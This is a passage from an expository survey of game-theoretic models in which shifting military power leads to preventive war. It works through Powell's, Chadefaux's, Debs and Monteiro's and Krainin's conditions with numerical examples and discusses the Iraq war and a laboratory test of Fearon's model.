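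If A makes all the demands, it will later hold B to its war value, 0.24 of each prize. Yielding is then worth at most 2.66 to B, 0.5 now and 2.16 in the future, so B fights over a jump of only 0.05. If B makes the offers, it has to give A only 0.56 of each later prize and keeps 0.44, so yielding is worth up to 4.46 to B, and the jump would have to be about 0.28 before B preferred war. Powell explains that a side that sets the terms gets most of what peace saves, which partly offsets a loss of power. When the dissatisfied side sets all the terms, a jump of any size can still cause war between patient sides, as Fearon found, even though war now permanently destroys a share of what is at stake.

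The same is true of a rise that comes from outside the bargaining. The inefficiency condition marks the point beyond which no bargaining procedure can keep the peace, and below it a lot depends on the procedure. Here is the earlier example again, with p = 0.3, d = 0.2, δ = 0.95 and a war value of 11.2 for B:

| A's chance of winning next period | Most that waiting can be worth to B under any procedure | Most that waiting can be worth to B if A sets all the terms |
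|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 15.14 | 11.34 |
| 0.33 | 14.98 | 11.18 |
| 0.45 | 13.16 | 9.36 |
| 0.57 | 11.34 | 7.54 |
| 0.60 | 10.88 | 7.08 |

If A sets all the terms, as in Fearon's 1995 model, today's prize is B's only compensation for growing weaker. Powell analyses such a model in a later survey chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. In it, war follows when the fall in the weaker side's war value is larger than the prize available today. Here the threshold is a jump of about 0.029. So the first of the ten steps of 0.03, which easily passed the general test, would cause war, though by a margin of less than 0.02. In the table, a step of 0.02 is safe under both procedures.

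### How much rests on the assumptions

The threat of war in these models arises because A cannot give B enough today, and relaxing the assumptions slightly can remove it. In the jump from 0.3 to 0.6, B was short by 0.32. If A could borrow that amount against its future income and hand it over today, B would not attack. Powell mentions credit and foreign aid as possible remedies, although a loan passes part of the problem to the lender, who has to trust A to repay. A recession that shrinks today's prize leaves A with less to offer and makes war more likely.

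Enforcement has a similar effect. If an outside power could stop A from using its new strength for one period after the jump to 0.6, A could credibly give B two whole prizes instead of one. Waiting would then be worth up to 11.34 to B, enough to keep the peace. For a jump to 0.9, the guarantee would have to last nine periods. When the jump is moderate, the prediction of war therefore depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can enforce anything, since even a temporary guarantee could prevent it.

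The models also treat each side as a single actor. Powell shows that when a state contains two factions, war can occur even if the balance of power between states does not change. Suppose the states are evenly matched and d = 0.2. As a single actor, the first state would accept any share above 0.4, and its opponent would concede up to 0.6. But the faction in power expects to keep office with probability 0.4 if there is peace and 0.9 if the state fights and wins. Whichever faction is out of power gets a tenth of the state's income, the minimum needed to prevent a coup. The ruling faction will then refuse any settlement that gives the state less than about 0.78, which is more than the opponent would concede, so no peaceful deal is possible. Peace would shift power within the state, and the faction that gains from peace cannot commit to compensating the one that loses.

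Commitment problems can also arise without a power shift, when deterrence is expensive. Most bargaining models leave this out by treating armies as free until they are used. Suppose that two patient sides must each spend 11 per cent of their combined resources on arms every period to deter the other. Peace leaves them 78 per cent to consume between them, while the winner of a war that destroys 20 per cent of those resources could disarm and consume the remaining 80 per cent. At least one side will therefore prefer war. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship.

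A stronger objection is that many wars don't end the way they do in Powell's models, where war is a single lottery that eliminates the loser and, with it, the commitment problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 ended before either side had won a total military victory. If a commitment problem caused those 67 wars, something other than total victory must have solved it.

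In their own model, a war is a series of battles. Each battle uses up resources and may end in one side's collapse, and the sides can negotiate before every battle. A side that attacks an unprepared enemy runs no risk of collapse in that battle. Peace holds only if the victim of a surprise attack would then fight on for long enough to make the attack unprofitable. Let q be the chance that a battle ends the war by collapse, and n the number of battles that the sides' combined resources could pay for if they divided them so as to run out together. Peace is impossible if

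q²(n − 1) + (1 − q)<sup>n</sup> > 1

With q = 0.3, this holds when n is 12 and fails when n is 11. Two sides able to fight 12 battles must therefore fight at least once, and after that destruction a surprise attack is no longer worth enough to rule out peace. Even then, the threat to fight to the end is hard to believe because both sides would rather settle early, so they can make peace only at certain moments in the war.

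Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that large, rapid shifts of power are not sufficient for war. The inequality above is their version of Powell's condition, and their conclusion does not refute his theorem. They point out that he takes the war values as given, while in their model the size of the shift depends on how long each side would go on fighting. This leaves the question of why the sides do not choose strategies that make the shift smaller.

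Powell doubted whether real shifts are large enough. He thought that differences in economic growth change military power too slowly to cause war through this mechanism, though he acknowledged that it is hard to find realistic numbers for such simple models. In the survey chapter, he called a shift larger than the whole bargaining surplus "substantively suspect". The best statistical evidence he could cite came from American state politics, where a few seats can give one party control of a legislature. De Figueiredo found that weak parties in temporary control were more likely to give governors the power to veto single budget items, and with Richard Vanden Bergh he found that Democrats were more likely to impose procedural rules on state agencies when they expected to lose control. In these cases the constitution turns a small change in votes into a large change in power, but no rule has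 that effect on armies.

A military balance can change abruptly when a third party changes its policy, a possibility the two-player models leave out. Fearon and the political scientist David Laitin studied 30 civil wars, chosen at random from the 139 that began after 1945. They found that changes in foreign support often coincided with the end of a war, and that most of these changes did not result from events in the war.

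The models also assume that neither side can influence the shift, which is doubtful. A side that sees its position getting worse can move money from civilian spending to arms and make up some of the difference, so a large economic shock need not cause a large shift in the balance of power. Powell recognised this gap and wanted later work to explain where the shifts come from and to let the two sides influence them.

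## 2011 to 2014: shifts that are chosen, hidden or negotiated

In Powell's models, A grows stronger whether it wants to or not, and B can only accept this or fight. But governments choose many of the actions that change the balance of power, such as building battleships, moving troops to a border and starting weapons programmes. A side that knows its growth will provoke an attack may be able to slow that growth, give it up in a deal or never begin it. It may also try to arm in secret.

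### Bargaining over the shift itself

Fearon mentioned in 1995 that a rising side might hand over some of the sources of its new strength. The political scientist Thomas Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, built a model to find out when this works. In it, A and B divide a territory of size 1 in each of two rounds. A proposes a division, and B accepts it or fights. The winner of a war holds the whole territory for the rest of the game, and each side pays a fixed cost for fighting. If the two sides can bargain only over territory, they fight in the first round when

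δp<sub>2</sub> > (1 + δ)p<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)

B has only one later round to worry about, so a shift causes war here only if A's chance of winning more than doubles. Chadefaux's *Negotiating Power* (2009), the doctoral thesis behind the article, gives an example in which δ is 0.9, war costs B 0.2, and A's chance will rise from a third to three quarters. In the second round, B will get only what fighting would then be worth to it, 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05. Even if A gives up the whole territory in the first round, B's total is 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 1.045. Fighting at once is worth about 1.07, so B attacks.

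In the thesis, Chadefaux also argues that meeting more often does not help if the sides still bargain only over territory. This seems to conflict with Powell's condition, under which frequent talks make any smooth rise safe. The results differ because A sets all the terms here. If the time between talks is halved, A's power rises half as much per round, but today's prize, which is all that A can offer B in return, is also worth half as much. In the earlier example where A set all the terms, halving the length of a period lowers the largest safe rise per period from 0.029 to about 0.014.

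Chadefaux then adds a stock of military resources, also of size 1, and makes A's chance of winning depend on its share of them. An offer now divides both the territory for this round and the resources that will determine the odds in a war next round. With this one change, the sides never fight in equilibrium, however large the shift would have been.

To prove this, he shows that A always has at least one offer that both sides prefer to war. A can propose to leave military resources unchanged and take a share of territory equal to its present chance of winning. B does at least as well as it would by fighting now. A does better than it would by fighting, because it avoids its own cost of war and can later claim what B would give up to avoid one. In the example, B gets 1.09 from this offer and 1.07 from war, while A gets 0.81 from the offer and 0.43 from war.

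A doesn't have to give up its whole rise. B needs a total of 1.07 and doesn't care whether it comes as land now or strength later. If A gives up all the territory in the first round, B will accept a rise in A's chance of winning to about 0.73, so A has to forgo only the rise from there to 0.75. If A keeps a fifth of the territory, its chance can rise only to about 0.5.

This result is consistent with Powell's theorem, which applies when every efficient course of play includes too large a shift in power. If A can trade its power away, there is an efficient course in which the balance of power never shifts. B can trust the deal because A no longer has the means to demand more. The proof assumes that A can always give up enough power to cancel any growth it would otherwise have had, and that B can see that it has done so.

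### When power cannot be traded

The historical cases Chadefaux collects suggest that states often bargain this way. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. After the First World War, the United States was on course to overtake the British fleet, and the rivalry caused tension. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their navies, scrapping 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. These cases cannot show that war would have followed without a deal. Chadefaux adds that most restraint leaves no record, because a state that expects trouble may never build the ships. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test.

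One reason bargaining over power sometimes fails is that some sources of strength, such as morale, training or knowledge, cannot be handed over. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because these things win wars only in combination with soldiers and weapons, which a state can give up. But a state that scraps its weapons and keeps its knowledge may be able to rebuild them, which would make the concession temporary.

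A country may also be unable to give up the right amount of power. Its first nuclear weapon changes its power all at once, so it may have to choose between a concession too small to reassure its rival and one so large that the country itself would need reassurance. In the thesis, Chadefaux had doubted that such jumps were common, since states can reduce both the number and the force of their warheads. That solves the problem for a country with a large arsenal, but not for one about to build its first bomb.

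The difficulty is greater when the same thing provides both wealth and strength. Chadefaux notes that China might be unwilling to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. Land has this double role in Fearon's 1996 model, yet the sides still keep the peace by moving the border in small steps. Chadefaux shows that this may fail if one side is less patient than the other.

In an example from Chadefaux's 2009 thesis, A holds a quarter of the territory, and its chance of winning a war is the square root of its share, or 0.5. War costs each side 0.1. A cares only about the present, while B values the second round as much as the first. A expects 0.4 from a war, so it will accept no less than 0.4 of the land. But that much land would raise its chance of winning to 0.63, so B will let it have no more than about 0.38. If A cared about the future as much as B does, it would accept 0.38, because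 its new strength would bring it more in the next round. The gap of 0.02 causes a war only because A puts no value on that later gain. Chadefaux found that the gap closes if the sides can renegotiate often enough, as in Fearon's model.

A third country can also make disarmament too dangerous. Suppose A can satisfy B only by weakening itself, but also has a dispute with C. Chadefaux finds that A will fight B if the concession would leave it too exposed to C. For example, suppose A and B are evenly matched. C would beat A with probability 0.2 if A had first defeated B and taken its land, 0.6 if A had lost to B, and 0.55 if A had made the concession. If A fights B, C's average chance of beating A is 0.4, so the concession raises that chance by 0.15. With δ at 0.9, A prefers to fight B if the two sides' combined costs of that war are below about 0.13.

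According to the 2009 thesis, what matters is whether A can make a cut that weakens it against only one rival. Iran could limit its long-range missiles without becoming weaker against its neighbours, but a state that halves its army becomes weaker against everyone.

Domestic politics can also obstruct a deal. In 1930 a would-be assassin attacked the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he signed a treaty limiting the navy. A later government may abandon the deal too, which is itself a commitment problem.

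### Arming in secret

In Chadefaux's model, both sides always know how the military resources are divided. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro dropped this assumption in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They argued that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to build up military strength, and that a rival can deter such decisions only if it can see them.

In their model, A decides whether to pay for new weapons. The weapons change the balance of power only after a delay, and B can attack in the meantime. Before deciding whether to attack, B gets a signal about what A has done. The signal may be clear, or it may miss the programme entirely. In a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake called the delay the model's key innovation.

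In a simplified version with the earlier numbers, A and B are evenly matched, δ is 0.9, and war would destroy a fifth of the value of all future prizes, so war is worth 4 to each. In peace they split equally what they save by not fighting, so each gets half of every prize, a stream worth 5. At a cost of 1, A can start a programme that will raise its chance of winning a war to 0.8 from the next period on, which would raise its share of each prize to 0.74.

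| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A does not arm | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |
| A arms | A gets 6.16, B gets 2.84 | A gets 3, B gets 4 |

If B can see what A is doing, it will attack as soon as A starts to arm, because attacking gives it 4 and letting A arm gives it only 2.84, or 3.34 if B gets all of today's prize. A expects this and does not arm, because arming would give it 3 and not arming gives it 5. B sees that A has not armed and has no reason to attack, so the threat of preventive war keeps the peace.

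Suppose instead that B cannot see whether A is arming until the weapons are ready. If B trusted A and waited, A would gain by arming. If A always armed, B would always attack, and A would do better not to arm. In equilibrium, therefore, both sides choose at random. A arms with a probability of 46 per cent, and B attacks with a probability of 54 per cent without knowing whether A is arming. More than half of these attacks hit a side that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro call such wars "mistaken", although B acts reasonably on what it knows.

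Between these extremes, say B detects a programme with some probability and never raises a false alarm:

| Chance that B detects arming | How often A arms | How often B attacks | Attacks on a side that is not arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 54% | 54% |
| 25% | 53% | 37% | 34% |
| 37% or more | never | never | none |

Once B has a 37 per cent chance of detecting arming, the risk of war deters A, and B can safely wait even when it sees nothing. At 25 per cent, A arms slightly more often than it would if B had no chance of detecting it, because B is a little reassured when it sees no evidence and attacks less.

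### What becomes of "large and rapid"

In Powell's account, a shift causes war if it is large enough within one period to meet the inefficiency condition. When A chooses the shift and B can see the choice, a large shift helps prevent war. B's threat to attack is credible because B would rather fight than live with a much stronger A. But if war would destroy half of all future benefits, attacking would be worth only 2.5 to B, while living with an armed A would be worth 3.65. B would then let A arm openly, and power would shift peacefully.

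A large shift is still more dangerous than a small one when B's information is poor, because A has more to gain if its weapons programme goes undetected. If the weapons raised A's chance of winning to 0.95 instead of 0.8, B would need a 53 per cent chance of detecting the programme to deter it, up from 37 per cent.

Speed also matters because B has to notice the programme and attack before A finishes it. The danger therefore depends on how long A takes to arm compared with how long B needs to find out and respond. A ten-year programme can lead to war if B cannot detect it, while a one-year programme may not if B would learn of it in the first month.

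None of this helps much if power shifts because one economy is growing faster than another. B may see the growth clearly, but A's government did not choose it the way it would choose to build a bomb, and may be unable or unwilling to stop it. Powell's condition still applies to such shifts unless A can offset its growth by giving up something else.

### Paying a rival not to arm

B can also try to make arming pointless by offering A a better deal. William Spaniel, then a doctoral student at the University of Rochester, pointed out that states build weapons to get better terms. If B offers nearly the same terms now, A saves the cost of the weapons and has no reason to build them, even if it could do so without B seeing.

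Whether B prefers this to war depends on the cost of arming. In the example, A would need at least 0.63 of every prize to give up a programme that costs 1. That would leave B with a stream worth 3.7, so B would rather fight. If the programme cost 1.5, A would settle for 0.57, and B would keep 4.3, which is better than war. If it cost more than about 2.2, A would not arm even with an equal split, so B would not need to offer more. A therefore does better when arming is fairly expensive. It can expect 5.7 when the programme costs 1.5, but only about 4.5 when it costs 1, because the two sides may then fight.

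Spaniel uses this result to explain what weapons inspectors are for. Debs and Monteiro's model treats inspections mainly as a source of information, and inspectors can never see everything. But inspectors can also make the cheapest and most convenient sites unusable. The state would then have to build its weapons somewhere more expensive, so it will accept a smaller offer for not building them. Debs and Monteiro agreed that later work should consider this effect.

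### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The US government said that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction, but after the war it became clear that Iraq had no such weapons and no consistent programme to make them. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue that the invasion was a mistaken preventive war of the sort their model predicts, whereas many people have attributed it to misperception or irrational leaders.

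On their account, the Bush administration believed that a nuclear weapon would protect Saddam from American military action, which would be a large and rapid shift in power. It expected a war against a non-nuclear Iraq to be easy, given how easily the United States had won in 1991. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made the administration less confident that its intelligence agencies would detect a threat in time, and more worried that Iraq might pass a weapon to terrorists. In September 2002, Saddam agreed to let United Nations inspectors in for the first time in nearly four years, but their findings were ambiguous. When the administration could not get proof that Iraq had disarmed, it attacked.

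Debs and Monteiro also use the theory to explain why the United States did not attack North Korea, which really did have a nuclear programme. North Korea could have done enormous damage to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons, so a preventive war would have been far more destructive. A nuclear weapon would also have changed less, because the United States already had few options against North Korea. This resembles the case above in which war would destroy half of everything and B lets A arm.

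Lake had argued that information and commitment problems are always present in international politics, so they cannot explain why the United States attacked Iraq in particular. Debs and Monteiro replied that these problems, though always present, vary in severity and were unusually severe in Iraq after 2001. Lake was not persuaded, and wrote that being able to build a rational model that predicts preventive war does not make it the right model. A commentator in Washington Monthly agreed with him. Debs and Monteiro had argued that a preventive strike on Iran's nuclear programme would be too costly, and the commentator asked how that could be true of a strike on a few facilities if it was not true of invading Iraq and occupying it for nearly a decade. The commentator also could not see how the theory explained the American plan, from the outset, to occupy Iraq and make it a democracy.

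Spaniel objected that Iraq's behaviour had changed before the war. By mid-February 2003, 100,000 American troops were in Kuwait, and Saddam could see that the threat was real. Hans Blix, who led the inspections, later recalled that the Iraqis had become "almost frantic" in supplying documents and finding people to interview. If uncertainty had caused the crisis, Spaniel argued, the United States would have reopened negotiations then, but the Bush administration ignored the change. Debs and Monteiro replied that Blix's reports to the United Nations were ambiguous until the end, despite what he wrote in his memoirs. They added that even if Washington had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no programme, it could not have been sure of detecting a later one.

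This reply makes the theory harder to disprove, because no inspection could have settled what Iraq might do in later years. The theory also relies on the administration's belief that an Iraqi bomb would change a great deal, which Debs and Monteiro accept a rationalist theory cannot explain. Their model shows how a government with that belief, and with doubts about its own intelligence, could decide to attack a country that was not arming. The case for applying it to Iraq depends largely on whether the administration really held the beliefs it professed.

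## 2015 to 2017: slow shifts that last can also end in war

Powell doubted that economic growth shifts power fast enough to cause a war on its own. He measured yearly changes in the balance between great powers from 1816 to 1990, and the largest was 6.8 per cent. If we read that as a rise of 0.068 in one side's chance of winning, his one-period condition makes war certain between patient sides only when fighting would destroy less than about 6 per cent of the prize.

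In *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (online 2015, print 2017), Colin Krainin found that even a slow shift in power can cause war if it lasts long enough. In his model, as in Powell's, both sides know everything about each other, but the shift can take any number of periods. He derived a condition for war that covers more cases than the earlier ones, including these slow shifts.

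### Looking past the next period

Powell's test compares war today with the best that B, the declining side, could get if it waited one period. Krainin lets B look ahead to any later date. Take some date k periods from now. The best peace B could possibly have until then is one in which A hands over every prize. From that date on, A will insist on at least its war value, W<sub>A</sub>(t+k), so B can keep at most V − W<sub>A</sub>(t+k), where V is again the value of the whole flow of prizes. B attacks now if

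W<sub>B</sub>(t) > (1 + δ + … + δ<sup>k−1</sup>) + δ<sup>k</sup>[V − W<sub>A</sub>(t+k)]

The right side simplifies to V − δ<sup>k</sup>W<sub>A</sub>(t+k). Putting in the war values and dividing by V gives

δ<sup>k</sup>p<sub>t+k</sub> − p<sub>t</sub> > d/(1 − d)

With k = 1 this is Powell's condition. But B can make the same comparison for every later date, and if the condition holds for any of them, peace is ruled out. B therefore only needs to check the date at which A's discounted power is highest. If A's rise is quick and then stops, that date is when the rise is complete. If the rise is very slow, that date may come earlier, because discounting eventually outweighs further growth.

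Like Powell's proof, this argument holds no matter who makes the offers. It also makes an assumption very favorable to peace, that A is willing to receive nothing until the chosen date.

### Why smaller steps do not help

Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.6 over one year, with d = 0.2 and a discount rate of 5 per cent a year. War now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the whole flow to B. If B waits, the most it can get during the year is every prize, which comes to about 0.05 of the flow. After that, A could get 0.48 by fighting, so B can keep at most 0.52, which is worth 0.49 today. B attacks because waiting is worth at most about 0.54, less than the 0.56 from war now.

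This calculation does not depend on how often the two sides talk during the year. The next table shows how far A's discounted future power exceeds its present power, both one step ahead, as in Powell's test, and a full year ahead. War is certain if either figure is above 0.25.

| How often they renegotiate | Rise per step | Excess one step ahead | Excess one year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 0.300 | 0.271 | 0.271 |
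| Every month | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.271 |
| Every week | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.271 |

With weekly talks, the one-step figure falls to a fiftieth of the threshold, but war is as certain as before. Ten steps of 0.03 are safer than one step of 0.3 if each takes as long as the single jump, because the whole rise then takes ten times as long. If the ten steps fit into the same total time, B gains nothing from them.

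To see where the one-step test goes wrong, suppose the sides meet monthly. After a month A could get 0.26 of the flow by fighting, so under the test B gets the other 0.74 from then on. But B knows that A cannot keep that promise, because A will be stronger again a month later and much stronger by the end of the year. The most B can count on from next month is about 0.54. War does follow whenever Powell's condition holds, but the condition misses cases in which each promise seems possible to keep for a month but A cannot keep them all.

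### The same condition in years

A period in these models can be a week or a decade, so the condition is easier to use in calendar time. Let r be the discount rate per year and T the number of years until A's power reaches p<sub>T</sub>. Krainin's condition then works out as

e<sup>−rT</sup>p<sub>T</sub> − p<sub>0</sub> > d/(1 − d)

War is certain if A's later power, discounted back to today, exceeds its present power by more than d/(1 − d). Solving for T gives the time within which the rise has to be complete for war to be certain:

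T < (1/r) × ln[p<sub>T</sub> / (p<sub>0</sub> + d/(1 − d))]

For the rise from 0.3 to 0.6 with d = 0.2, the logarithm is ln(0.6/0.55), or about 0.087. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, any path that completes the rise within about 1.7 years leads to war, whether it is smooth or jagged. At 2 per cent, the limit is about 4.3 years.

These are still fairly quick shifts. The picture changes if the rise does not stop at 0.6. Here A again starts at 0.3, and d is 0.2:

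| A's chance of winning ends at | Years allowed at 5% | Average rise per year | Years allowed at 2% | Average rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.172 | 4.3 | 0.069 |
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 0.083 | 12.1 | 0.033 |
| 0.8 | 7.5 | 0.067 | 18.7 | 0.027 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.061 | 24.6 | 0.024 |
| 1.0 | 12.0 | 0.059 | 29.9 | 0.023 |

At a discount rate of 2 per cent, a rise of seven points a year has to continue for more than four years before war is certain. A rise of just over two points a year is enough if it lasts thirty years and ends with A sure to win. If war would destroy only a tenth of the prize, a point and a half a year over thirty years is enough.

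Halving the discount rate doubles the time in every row. In the limit where both sides value the distant future as much as the present, r is zero and only the total size of the shift matters, so a rise of 0.3 spread over a century would be as dangerous as the same rise overnight. A keeps B from fighting by giving it the prizes that arrive while A is growing, and to a patient B, a few years of prizes are small compared with what it stands to lose. If leaders care mainly about their next few years in office, r is high and the same slow shift gives them little reason to fight.

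The starting point also matters. At 5 per cent, a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 makes war certain if it takes less than 2.7 years, while a rise from 0.6 to 0.9 does so only if it takes less than 1.1 years. A rising side that is already strong would collect most of each prize if it made no concessions, so it has more to give up while it waits and can keep the peace for longer.

### Wars that start late

Krainin also found that when a shift causes war, the war may come only after a delay. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.35 over ten years, then jumps to 0.65 during the eleventh, and both sides foresee this from the start. The discount rate is 5 per cent and d is 0.2.

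At the outset, A's final power is eleven years away and has a present value of only 0.375. That exceeds A's current power by 0.075, well below the 0.25 gap that would rule out a peaceful deal, so B can wait. The gap passes 0.25 after a little more than nine years. From then on no peaceful deal is possible, and B attacks before the rapid growth begins.

Even when both sides know that a war is coming, they delay it because waiting lets them share nine years of prizes without destroying any. Peace followed by war preserves about 0.87 of the whole flow, compared with 0.8 if they fight immediately, and this leaves enough for A to compensate B for its slowly declining position. So in a world like this, a long stretch of successful bargaining is no evidence that bargaining will continue to succeed.

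The delay in this example comes from the acceleration. If A's power rises by the same amount every year, discounting has a larger effect as A's present power grows. The condition therefore becomes harder to meet over time, and a steady rise that does not meet it on the first day will not meet it later.

### When war destroys too much

A's chance of winning cannot rise above 1, which limits how bad B's future can become. Even an A certain to win could get only 1 − d by fighting, so B may still be able to keep d, the part A would lose in a war. B has reason to fight today only if its current war value, (1 − p<sub>0</sub>)(1 − d), is larger than d.

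If A starts at 0.3, this requires d to be below about 0.41. If war would destroy half of the value or more, no rise can meet the condition, wherever A starts and however large, fast or lasting the rise is. The earlier result for a single jump therefore holds for every path. A full nuclear exchange would very probably destroy more than half of anything two states could dispute, so in this model no forecast of decline makes such a war certain.

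Small changes in d matter a great deal below that point. For the rise from 0.3 to 0.6 at a 2 per cent discount rate, war is certain within 19 years if fighting destroys a tenth of the prize and within 4.3 years if it destroys a fifth. If it destroys a quarter, the condition never holds. Nobody can predict to within five percentage points how much a war will destroy, so these numbers of years are only rough.

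### What the condition leaves open

War is certain when Krainin's condition holds, and it can still happen when the condition fails. Whether it does then depends on who sets the terms, as in the one-period case.

If B makes all the offers, it can get the best peace the condition assumes, so the condition is exactly the line between peace and war. If A makes all the offers, B again gets only today's prize for waiting. With p = 0.3, d = 0.2 and a discount rate of 2 per cent, B then fights over a rise in p of little more than one percentage point in a single year, even if A would never grow any further. The general condition requires a rise of more than two points a year for three decades. For shifts between these two thresholds, the prediction depends on how the two sides bargain.

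The condition ignores that peace, like war, may waste resources. Suppose A's growth comes from an arms programme that both sides must fund with a tenth of the disputed revenue each year until A is certain to win. War now would make the programme unnecessary. With this spending included, the limit at 2 per cent in the last row of the table rises from 30 years to 36. A slow shift wastes more than a fast one because the programme runs for longer.

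Doubt about the future greatly weakens B's reason for war. The longer the shift, the more B has to rely on a forecast. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to grow until it is certain to win a war or to stall at a 0.3 chance of winning. A's expected chance of winning is then 0.65, which cuts the time limit from 30 years to about eight at a discount rate of 2 per cent. A thirty-year decline therefore gives a government a reason for war only if it is confident about the thirtieth year, and few governments should be.

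### Real shifts between great powers

This changes how we should read Powell's count. Its largest yearly change, 6.8 per cent, looks like strong evidence against preventive war only if we ask whether a single year's change could have caused one. Krainin used the same numbers to ask what happens if such changes persist. In the table, a shift of 6.8 points a year is enough for preventive war at either discount rate if it continues for seven or eight years. At the 2 per cent discount rate, a third of that yearly shift is enough if it continues for a generation.

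He gives the same answer to Debs and Monteiro, who traced most large and rapid shifts to decisions to arm. They were right that economic growth rarely produces a large shift quickly, but that does not mean only a decision to arm can cause a preventive war.

Krainin saw his result as a link between the bargaining model and the older theory of power transitions, in which Organski had described rises and declines that take decades. Powell's condition explained little about these slow shifts. Krainin's result extends the model to cover them, but it shows only that they can lead to war in the model. Converting a yearly change in measured strength into a change in the chance of winning takes much guesswork, and the count shows how large the biggest yearly change was, not how long such changes last. A shift of 6.8 points that reversed the following year would not cause war through Krainin's mechanism.

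### Ways out of a long decline

Later work has mostly asked how the two sides could avoid the war. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen 2021) mentions two answers. Schram showed in 2021 that a declining side may prevent war by starting low-level conflicts that slow its rival's growth. In the example of the rise from 0.3 to 0.6 at 5 per cent, B would need to stretch the rise past 1.7 years to escape certain war, and it might lose far less that way than by fighting. Krainin and colleagues showed in 2022 that open capital markets can also solve the problem, which is Powell's point about credit. When the rise takes one year, B's best peace is worth less to it than war by about 0.017 of the whole flow, or a third of one year's prize, and an A that could borrow that much could pay B the difference.

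Liu and Wen propose that the rising side can make the prize less attractive. They add a trade barrier to Fearon's 1995 model, which holds down the value of the market the two sides are dividing. Only the rising side can remove the barrier, and it cannot be restored once removed. "War" can mean an embargo or a tariff war as well as an armed one. They assume that the barrier stays forever after a war.

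With Fearon's numbers (δ = 0.9, a war cost of 1 for each side and a rise in A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8), B attacks because war is worth 4 to it and waiting at most 1.9. If a barrier cuts each period's prize to 0.4, war is worth only 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 to B, because the winner inherits a poor market. If B waits, A will grow stronger and then remove the barrier, and B's small share of the full market is worth 0.9 today. A then needs to give B only 0.1 from the current prize to keep the peace. A's own payoff is 8.4, against 4 if it removes the barrier at once and has to fight. The barrier has to cut the prize to less than about 0.48 to prevent war.

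The assumption about what happens after a war is the weak point, because the winner would have a strong incentive to open the market. Liu and Wen reply that the result holds as long as war makes efficient trade much less likely. That seems reasonable for a bitter trade war but less so for a conquest.

They apply the model to the United States and China. They argue that before China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, barriers kept the Chinese market small and a trade war was not worth fighting for the United States, even though power was already shifting towards China. Joining removed many of the barriers and trade grew enormously, and in 2018 the United States began a trade war. This sequence fits the model, but it is one case with many competing explanations. The seventeen years between the two events are also hard to reconcile with a model in which power shifts once,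 between the first period and the second.

A would have to give up more for the remedy if the shift were slow. In the example, A gives up 0.6 of a single prize, and the danger is over by the next period. If A's power took thirty years to grow, A would probably have to keep its own market closed for much of that time, which might well slow the growth that the barrier was meant to protect.

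## Tests in the laboratory and in the historical record

Experimenters can set p, δ and the cost of war, which historians have to guess at. Laboratory tests therefore match the models more closely than any war does, although students playing for a few dollars may not behave like governments.

### Playing Fearon's game for money

In Fearon's 1995 model, war becomes more likely as the two sides care more about the future. Tingley (2011) tested this in *The Dark Side of the Future* with 72 students, who played the game in pairs without any story about states or armies. In each round, player A proposed how to divide a resource worth 1, and player B could accept or choose a lottery. The lottery cost each player 0.2, and the winner took the whole resource in every later round. A's chance of winning was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 from the second round on.

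After each round, a computer decided at random whether the game continued. The probability of continuing, which serves as δ, was 0.7 for half the students and 0.3 for the other half.

When the chance of another round is 0.7, fighting in the first round is worth 2.13 to B. If B accepts an offer instead, A will leave B only 0.24 in each later round, so accepting even the whole resource is worth only 1.56, and B should always fight. This shift also meets Powell's general condition, so no other way of bargaining would have prevented the fight. When the chance is 0.3, fighting is worth only 0.8, and A can prevent it by offering B 0.73 of the resource.

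Each student played 11 opponents and then went through the whole series again. B rejected the first offer this often:

| Chance that the game goes on | Prediction | First series | Second series | Second series, offers of 0.7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | never | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| 0.7 | always | 54% | 63% | 61% |

The difference is in the direction Fearon's model predicts, but it appeared only after practice, and the 12-point gap in the second series could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.08, one-sided). The evidence is stronger for generous offers, where the gap was 26 points. The difference is still notable because a longer future usually makes people cooperate more in the better-known prisoner's dilemma.

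In both groups, the students were far from the predicted rates. When the game was likely to be short, about half the pairs fought although they had no need to, in large part because A offered too little. A's offers averaged 0.56 in the first series and 0.63 in the second, and B is right to refuse anything below 0.73. When the game was likely to be long, more than a third of the B players accepted, and lost at least 0.57 on average if A then behaved as the model predicts. They may have disliked the gamble of fighting, which left B with nothing three times in ten, or hoped that A would be more generous later.

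As Tingley notes, the experiment changed the relative cost of fighting as well as the weight of the future. The two players together lost 0.4 in a fight, which is 12 per cent of everything at stake in the longer game but 28 per cent in the shorter one. In Powell's terms, d was lower and δ higher in the longer game, and both differences favour war.

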